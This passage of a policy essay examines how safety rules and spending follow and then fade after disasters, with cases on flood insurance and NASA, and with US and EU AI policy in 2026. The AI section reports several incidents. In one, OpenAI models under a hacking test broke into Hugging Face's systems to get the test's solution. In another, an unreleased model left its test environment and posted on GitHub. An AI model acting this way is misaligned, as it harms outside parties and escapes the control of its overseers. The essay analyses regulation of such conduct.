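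The other cases give Coglianese and Carrigan less support. The FDA gained power after both drug disasters. The Kemeny Commission and Japan's parliamentary inquiry did blame regulators, but only after investigations that found specific failures. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observes that studies after a crisis often find that policy gave too little weight to extreme events. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, a bipartisan commission found that the levee system's designers had prepared for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe ones. TEPCO's tsunami preparations had a similar weakness.

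*Policy Shock* suggests that governments should create standing expert agencies to investigate crises and recommend reforms. Balleisen cites the NTSB as a model. Its record on train control only partly supports the idea, because the FRA, not the NTSB, compared the costs with the benefits. Investigators can establish what would have prevented a crash, but Congress also needs to know whether prevention is worth $13 billion.

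## How safety spending declines after a disaster

Congress has never repealed the core duties it created after Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide, Bhopal or Chatsworth. But a law can stay in force while the protection it provides shrinks. Erosion is the later weakening of a safety regime through repeal, exemptions, smaller budgets or less inspection. Firms can also cut their own safety spending without any change in the rules. Four things can therefore decline separately:

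- The statute. Repeal takes a vote of the legislature, which gives the law's supporters a chance to block it.
- The detailed rules. An agency can rewrite these without a vote in Congress, though it usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments first.
- The regulator's budget and inspections. Supporters have to win this money again every year, and inflation shrinks a flat budget without anybody voting to cut it.
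- Firms' own spending and care. A manager can postpone maintenance or leave a safety job vacant, and outsiders may not find out until something fails.

The statute usually lasts longest, because the most people have to agree to undo it. The offshore drilling and chemical accident rules have changed direction with each recent change of party in the White House, while the laws behind them stayed much the same. Firms' own caution can probably decline fastest, but few firms publish what they spend on safety. The clearest measurements of how concern fades come from flood insurance, because each household's decision is recorded.

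### Flood insurance after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate federal policy. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used 18 years of insurance records to study 643 large floods. The government charges nearly the same price before and after a flood, so a rise in purchases mostly reflects a change in how likely people think another flood is. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with insurance rose immediately, peaked at 9 percent above its usual level and then fell steadily until, after nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also finds that recent floods raise purchases only briefly.

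Most communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood should barely change a well-informed resident's estimate of flood risk. Gallagher simulated people who used the whole record since 1958, and the changes in their estimates did not match what homeowners did. People in places that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded community also bought more insurance, with an increase about a third as large as in the flooded community. They did so whether or not the two places had similar flood histories, which looks more like the availability heuristic than careful learning.

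Forgetting may explain only part of the decline. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers who had never seen the flood also contributed. Regulators and companies have a similar problem when the staff who remember an accident retire.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disasters, government spending and American election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. An official who moved $1 million from relief to preparedness could therefore expect to prevent about $15 million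 of damage but lose votes for the president's party.

The $15 is an estimate for past spending, and a much larger program might return less per dollar. But the finding suggests that fading memory is not the only reason spending declines, since these voters did not reward preparedness even soon after a disaster. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on a later study that traced opposition to a lack of information about the benefits of preparedness, not to a lack of experience with disasters. If that is right, explaining those benefits better would do more to sustain spending than another flood would.

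### Drug firms after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error shifts a firm's attention toward safety and away from efficiency or innovation, and that the firm's attention later shifts back. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, they studied 146 drug firms between 1997 and 2004. After a serious drug error, firms ran larger clinical trials and published more articles about the results. The effect faded as press attention declined and as avoiding another error gave firms a false sense of security. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* also lists staff turnover, reorganizations and new leaders as causes.

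Larger trials and more articles are signs of effort, not direct evidence that the drugs became safer. A shift back away from safety is also not always a mistake. Polidoro says neither goal is necessarily better, and the history of the drug lag shows that patients can also die when new medicines come late. But he thinks a period without serious errors does not justify paying less attention to safety. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) applies the same argument to NASA, whose two space shuttle disasters were 17 years apart.

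### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that NASA had known about trouble with the seals and had come to accept it. The commission recommended a safety office that would be independent of the programs it checked and have direct authority throughout the agency.

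After the Challenger disaster, NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. The recovery cost $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the shuttle program's history between the two accidents.

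NASA both operates its spacecraft and is the main judge of their safety, so its budget pays for two of the four things that can decline: the inspector's resources and the operator's own care. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, the agency set a goal of cutting the shuttle budget by 3 to 5 percent a year. The table shows how large the cuts were.

| | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
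| Shuttle budget, before inflation | $4.05 billion | $3.27 billion | −19% |
| Contractors' shuttle staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA's own shuttle staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Of these, at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

The board estimates that the budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over the decade. Applying the inflation figures in its report to the years in the table gives a loss of about 32 percent, so the higher number may be based on a different starting year or price index. Either way, the loss was much larger than the 13 percent for NASA as a whole.

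In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less oversight by NASA. The agency's outside safety panel replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The next year NASA handed most shuttle operations, including many inspections, to a single contractor. It also cut mandatory government inspections by more than half. The head of the shuttle program at headquarters resigned when NASA reversed another reform by moving control of the program back to a field center in Houston.

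After two close calls on a shuttle flight in July 1999, NASA commissioned a review, and the reviewers warned that cost cutting was weakening the agency's risk management. NASA had been shrinking its staff through buyouts, early retirements and unfilled vacancies. It then stopped the reductions before reaching its target and announced that it would hire several hundred people. The shuttle workforce rose slightly in 2001 but fell again the following year. A five-year plan for upgrades, many of them for safety, shrank from $1.84 billion to $1.22 billion within a year, mainly because operating costs were rising.

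NASA never fixed some of the problems that contributed to the loss of Columbia in 2003, so not all of them reflect a decline in safety efforts after the 1986 Challenger disaster. The agency created a safety office after Challenger but did not give it the direct authority the Rogers Commission wanted. Safety staff at the field centers still got most of their money from the programs they oversaw. The GAO criticized this arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place at the time of Columbia's last flight.

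It is unclear how much the cuts contributed to the accident. Foam had hit shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, much as they had once treated the damaged seals. After Columbia's launch, engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Managers wanted proof of a "mandatory need", which the engineers could hardly provide without the photographs. More money might not have changed the managers' minds. But the Challenger and Columbia accidents both came after NASA had cut the safety staff whose job was to object. The board concluded that the agency's culture had as much to do with the Columbia accident as the foam did.

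The long run of successful flights also misled people. In September 2001 a NASA official told Congress that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. By early 2003 the shuttle had flown 87 missions in a row without a disaster. If the true chance of losing a shuttle was 2 percent per flight, the middle of the range a congressional research office had given in 1989, the chance of 87 successes in a row was 0.98⁸⁷, or about 17 percent. At a fifth of that risk, 0.4 percent per flight, it was about 71 percent. The streak was therefore some evidence of improvement, but much too little to establish it. With Columbia, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8 percent.

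### Fading memory and its rivals

At least four things other than people forgetting the disaster could explain a later decline in safety spending, and each would produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fading memory | Steady decline under both parties, faster where staff turnover is high, with a rebound after a near miss |
| Change of government | Sudden changes after elections, in both directions |
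| Industry pressure | Cuts to the provisions that cost firms most, following lobbying or a fall in profits |
| Better technology | Failure rates that fall before officials loosen a rule and stay low afterwards |
| A correct finding that the rule cost too much | A sound study before the change, and cuts that spare the most effective provisions |

Party politics doesn't explain NASA's cuts well, since they began under George H. W. Bush and continued under Bill Clinton, with the support of a Republican House after 1994. The slow decline and the brief rebound after the close calls of 1999 are more consistent with fading memory of the Challenger accident. But the 1991 savings goal was a reaction to a belief that NASA had overdone safety inspections after Challenger. The people who made this judgment about cost remembered the accident well. They may have been partly correct, since a 1994 outside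 review found that the first cuts came mainly from greater efficiency.

Budget pressure was probably the largest cause of the shuttle cuts. The end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for human space flight, and both parties wanted to reduce the federal deficit. In 1994 the White House budget office told NASA to pay for cost overruns on the International Space Station out of its human space flight budget. The shuttle was the only other large program in that budget, which helps explain why it lost so much more than the rest of the agency. The main contractor also stood to gain, because it kept 35 percent of any savings, but other contractors resisted joining the new arrangement. Fading memory of the disaster probably made the cuts easier to accept but was not the reason anyone proposed them.

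Among the earlier cases, changes of government best explain the reversals of the offshore and chemical rules. Faster drug approval comes closest to a reversal based on a correct finding that the old rules did too much harm. Researchers had measured the harm from delay, and later estimates suggest that the benefits of faster reviews outweighed their risks. The 2025 executive order directing the NRC to rewrite its rules is harder to classify because it combined a change of government with an old complaint about cost.

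Gallagher separated the effect of a flood from other changes by comparing flooded communities with ones that had not flooded. A similar study of regulators could compare inspection budgets in states that had a serious chemical accident with those in states that did not. If memory of an accident affects spending, budgets should rise mainly in the first group and then gradually fall back at a similar rate under either party. If budgets in both groups moved together after each election, memory would be a poor explanation.

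### Devices meant to prevent decline

The board expected the same decline after Columbia. *A Look Ahead* (2003), the last part of its report, warned that the energy the accident had given NASA would "inevitably dissipate over time".

One way to protect safety spending is to fund the regulator through fees on the firms it oversees, so that it depends less on the yearly competition for tax money. Congress can still influence a regulator funded this way. It attached review deadlines to the FDA's fees in 1992 and reduced some of the NRC's fees in 2024. Who sets the amount also matters. NASA's programs in effect bought safety services from the field centers, so a program short of money could buy less. A fee fixed by law avoids this problem because a firm cannot punish a strict inspector by paying less.

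Required reviews have a mixed record at NASA. Before every launch, managers had to sign a formal statement that the shuttle was ready. The board thought that because everyone signed, nobody was in effect accountable, and managers at these reviews repeatedly accepted the damaged seals and the falling foam. The board also read more than 50 earlier reports on NASA and found much the same warnings in several of them. But the review after the close calls of 1999 did help end the staff reductions. The board asked NASA to report to Congress every year on its reforms as part of the budget process, so that the people who control its funding would at least see the warnings.

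A permanent investigation or advisory board can keep working on the lessons of an accident after others lose interest, but it may lack the power to act on them. Congress created NASA's outside safety panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel was right about complacency in 1995, but in 1996 it judged that NASA's streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. The board that investigated the Columbia accident described the panel as independent but often not very influential. Train control was on the NTSB's list of most wanted reforms for 18 years before Congress acted, and the Chemical Safety Board has had to fight to avoid being shut down.

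The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is relatively immune to budget pressure. The Navy began it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 and restricted how deep each submarine could go until independent inspectors had certified it. Managers cannot waive a requirement, even on a tight schedule, unless separate technical and inspection authorities approve. The program also uses past accidents to train its staff. The Navy's separate reactor program has taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger disaster, and by 2003 it had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

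The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Independent checks may explain part of the gap, but the Air Force may also have used better-tested rockets or spent more on each one. The board chose these organizations because they had good records, so they can't be used to estimate how often independent safety authorities fail. They are still the most promising examples here, because someone outside the program could stop a launch or keep a submarine near the surface.

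Another approach is to make the safer choice continue by default. Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance for several years at a time or renewing it automatically, so that people stay insured after their fear subsides. A legislature can do something similar by writing a duty into a statute or committing inspection money for several years. But long commitments also preserve mistakes. For most homeowners, flood insurance costs 30 to 40 percent more than the damage it is expected to cover, and some may buy too much just after a flood. Multi-year commitments are better suited to measures such as inspector training, whose value changes little between accidents, than to expensive requirements that officials chose before they understood what caused the accident.

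## AI incidents of 2026 and the rules that followed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response, though its members had introduced several bills. Six AI companies had made voluntary promises to the White House, and California had enacted two safety laws with deadlines in 2028 and 2029. The US government's harshest action against an AI developer that year came in June, before the break-in, when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

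### What bound developers before the summer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, the most capable at any given time. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. A large developer must publish a safety framework, report on each new model it releases, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It does not have to meet a government safety standard or wait for permission. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

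California and New York require developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Their definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a break-in that caused no such harm.

SB 53 passed without a disaster, but it was a modest law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. There seems to be no published estimate of SB 53's cost to developers. Most of its duties involve writing and publishing documents, so the cost is probably small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Singer and colleagues describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies.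 Congress also started with disclosure after Bhopal and didn't require prevention until years later.

The European Union's AI Act went further on paper. Since August 2025 it had required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and to meet additional safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed some of them to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

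The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated the cost of those postponed duties. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. The firm using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. But the estimate predates ChatGPT and contains almost no information about the cost of making a frontier model safe.

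### Whether any American approval is binding

Federal policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, especially among Trump administration officials.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. The order also led to a voluntary program for testing frontier models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026)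 considers the most important clause to be the one stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

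OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), describes officials deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied giving approvals for releases.

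The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. The details were still secret in October, as Conner (2026) complains in *The Many Open Questions*.

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But export controls are binding once officials impose them, and the threat of more gives companies a strong reason to agree to "voluntary" requests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only. The center is critical of the administration, and Conner wrote both this article and the one on open questions, so the two articles are not independent assessments. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the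 right-leaning think tank FAI, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

An AI company seeking informal approval has no published standard to meet and no deadline to rely on. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, a drug company knew what to submit and how long officials had to object, and it could appeal to a court.

### The break-in and other incidents

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and they attacked Hugging Face to get the solution to the test. The agent carried out tens of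 thousands of actions over a weekend.

The day before, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company had paused the model. By September 10, CBS News was, in a video, calling an incident disclosed by Anthropic the fourth AI hacking incident of its kind. Reports of these incidents mention no deaths or injuries, so they are best described as near misses. The Hugging Face break-in was sudden and showed that worse harm was possible, which makes it a potential focusing event under Birkland's definition.

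Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. TEPCO had likewise failed to act on its engineers' tsunami calculations. OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit in California under a computer fraud law. If the plaintiffs win, developers could become more careful without a new statute.

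### Bills and warnings, July to September

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch bill. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

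Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act the same day. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces its core to a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier, before the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill in 2025 that would force developers to submit powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MeriTalk reports that the bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing. So Congress already had proposals to work with, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

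Warnings from people inside AI companies drove the next round of activity, in September, at least as much as incidents did. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a Senate bill might appear within a week. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the talks, which involved Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Rep. Whitesides's office describes another bill, on monitoring AI that improves itself, as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies.

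Other politicians did cite the incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called such losses of control "harbingers". Safety and consumer groups mentioned both the incidents and the whistleblowers in a letter requesting binding standards (ARI, 2026). The warnings and the incidents came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

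None of this produced a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing his own kill switch bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that neither their proposals nor Hawley's had a timetable for a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want to act before a recess that lasted until after the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

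The railroads fought the rail safety bill after East Palestine, but OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements. Industry support was evidently not enough without the backing of the Speaker and the president. A company can also favor regulation in general while resisting the versions that would cost it most.

California moved faster. In September, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organizations by 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law requires a kill switch.

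### The White House accord

On September 29 the chief executives of leading AI companies met President Trump, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, to give safety staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, to bring in independent evaluators, and to have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, and he continued to oppose legislation.

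The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board review. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

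American utilities also set up their own oversight body after Three Mile Island, but that body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected all of them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could fine or close a plant that ignored a problem. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and no regulator has comparable power if the auditor finds a problem.

### Anthropic's thresholds

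In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would let the federal government block a model that posed a "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Officials would also have to find that the threat was imminent and that no lesser measure would prevent the catastrophe. The bill would stop states from enforcing stricter safety laws.

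The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar" and thought the bill would be worse than doing nothing, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds came straight from California law and that the government would keep its other powers. He conceded that it may be time to reconsider the numbers.

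Cimino is right about where the figures came from. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, uses the same ones in its July text. But in SB 53 the definition mainly determines which risks a company must assess and write about, so a high threshold only reduces paperwork somewhat. In Anthropic's draft it also limits when the government can intervene. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly not have justified a blocking order, since nobody has suggested it put 50 people or $1 billion of property in imminent danger.

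### SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER

Three more ambitious bills were before Congress by early December. On November 19, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised FRONTIER. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

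| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Control over release | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Developer needs approval first | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding safety standards |
| Party support | Bipartisan | Democratic | Democratic |

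SAFE goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company increases its models' capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Even if Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

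The next table shows the status of the main measures in early December.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | California's SB 53 | Law |
| June 12 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, but lifted later in June |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch bill | Proposal |
| August | Federal framework for testing models | Promise, unpublished |
| September 9 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
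| September 29 | White House accord | Promise |
| October | Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal |
| November–December | SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER | Proposals |
| December 2 | EU ban on nudification apps | Law |

### Whether the proposals fit the incidents

The most capable model in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased and taking an internal test, so a rule requiring approval only before public release would not have covered it. SAFE fits the incident better than MONITOR's licensing on this point, because SAFE's evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The accord's promise to keep models from hacking other systems also addresses the incident directly, but nobody can enforce it.

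A kill switch would have been of limited use that weekend because Hugging Face did not know whose model was attacking it, and the government could not have ordered a shutdown without knowing which company to contact. The bill would be more useful against a model that kept causing harm after someone had identified it.

No one seems to have published an estimate of what the three federal bills would cost. Under the administration's informal controls, OpenAI waited 12 days to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, which gives a rough idea of one compliance cost, delay. Engineers and auditors probably cost little compared with a long delay to a leading product. SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities could therefore cost far more than its inspections, depending on how strict officials make the limits.

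### The European ban on nudification apps

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women and children. The EU was already considering an amendment to delay and simplify parts of its AI Act, and lawmakers added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

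This is the clearest case of a visible AI harm leading to a binding rule within a year. The victims were identifiable, and anyone could understand what had happened to them. As with the American new-drug clause of 1938, lawmakers attached the measure to a bill they already had. The measure also fits the harm closely and probably costs most firms little, because few legitimate businesses depend on such images. The outcry over Grok was enough to produce a narrow prohibition, but it did not stop the EU from postponing the much broader and more expensive duties on high-risk systems in the same amendment.

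### News coverage and AI rules

Most AI rules before 2026 did not follow a disaster. One blogger investigated what drove them using a database of world news, Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month, or about two a year, to one a month. In the same period, news coverage of AI was unusually positive and public searches rose sharply.

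The volume of news coverage did not help predict new rules once the analysis accounted for searches. Searches predicted more positive coverage (*p* = 0.006; a low *p* means that chance alone would rarely produce such a link), but coverage did not predict searches (*p* = 0.905). The tests could not show whether public attention leads to regulation or both were just rising together.

The analysis shows that AI rules can multiply without a disaster or a wave of frightening news. But it is weak evidence about the cause, because it rests largely on one jump after one product launch, when AI's capabilities and the money invested in it were also growing. It also counts all regulatory events equally, whether they are cheap disclosure rules or expensive mandates. The data end before the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show whether the Hugging Face break-in changed anything.

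The blogger also compared how quickly governments reacted. Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT about four months after its launch, using the EU's existing data protection law, while the AI Act took years to finish. The Commerce Department also used existing powers to impose its June 2026 export controls, which took effect while Congress was still discussing drafts.

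## What the record implies for costly AI rules before a disaster

By December 2026 AI agents had broken into several organizations' systems, but no AI accident was known to have killed as many people as Chatsworth, let alone Bhopal. Legislators who want expensive safety rules for AI therefore have to win support for them without the kind of event that preceded most such rules in other industries. Writers on AI policy hold at least four views, sometimes more than one at once: wait for evidence, act immediately, prepare for a smaller disaster, or stop counting on a disaster to help.

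### Waiting for evidence

People who favor waiting think early rules are likely to be expensive and to address the wrong danger. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, notes that printing, automobiles and airplanes all caused alarm that later faded, and that the real risks were often ones few people had foreseen. He also argues that big companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a startup. His example is the federal rule that operators must keep their drones in sight unless they get a waiver, which Amazon can pursue more easily than a new firm.

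His main argument is that existing law already covers AI. Fraud law applies when someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud, and negligence law applies to developers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Courts can settle the remaining questions through actual disputes.

The drug lag gives this view some support, and so does the fact that rules written after an accident tend to fit its cause better. But lawsuits are weakest at deterring the largest losses, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster as a $10 trillion one. Chisholm accepts that lawmakers may sometimes need a rule before anyone gets hurt, provided they name the danger, show why current law falls short and tailor the remedy. Current law seems to fall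 short when a disaster would bankrupt the firm responsible, so his argument allows narrow rules against very large harms.

Finance offers a different reason for caution. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano argues that Congress passes major financial laws during crises, before anyone understands what went wrong, using old proposals meant for other problems. The mistakes then persist. For example, Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from an audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its response to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. In slides published by the Hoover Institution (2024), Romano reports a statistical association between financial crises and new legislation.

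Romano thinks legislators cannot resist acting in a crisis, so a Congress that postpones AI rules until a disaster will probably write them under the crisis conditions she warns about. Waiting works better if officials also wait for investigators to report before they act. The NRC came close to this after Three Mile Island, when its action plan largely followed the Kemeny Commission's findings.

### Acting before the first disaster

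*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The strongest reason for hurrying is that the first real disaster may leave nobody alive to learn from it.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that a clear warning may never come. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not try clumsily and get caught, so one that does get caught is probably much weaker. Its developers can then blame the people who misused it, or promise that a smarter model would not have made the mistake. They also compare AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring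 near a leaky coolant line. But when a model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

We cannot tell from history whether the first AI disaster would be unrecoverable. People survived all seven earlier disasters and wrote rules afterwards, but if a technology had killed everyone, no one would be left to record it. The past is therefore poor evidence that such an event is either likely or unlikely.

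Governments sometimes act before anyone has died, but the makers of CFCs and the biologists working on recombinant DNA had their own reasons to accept limits. A ban on superintelligence would stop something that several leading AI companies are openly trying to build.

Nuclear history is an imperfect example of governments acting on theory alone, though supporters of early action sometimes prefer it as a comparison because leaders took nuclear weapons seriously on the word of physicists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. Before 1945, the governments that believed the physicists mostly responded by trying to build a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard campaigned during that period for secrecy about fission research, with limited success at best. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed putting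 all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but most of that discussion came after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union rejected the American version, the Baruch Plan, apparently because it would have preserved the American lead.

Warnings can still influence politicians without a disaster. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes how statements by Anthropic insiders affected Congress that September, though no vote followed.

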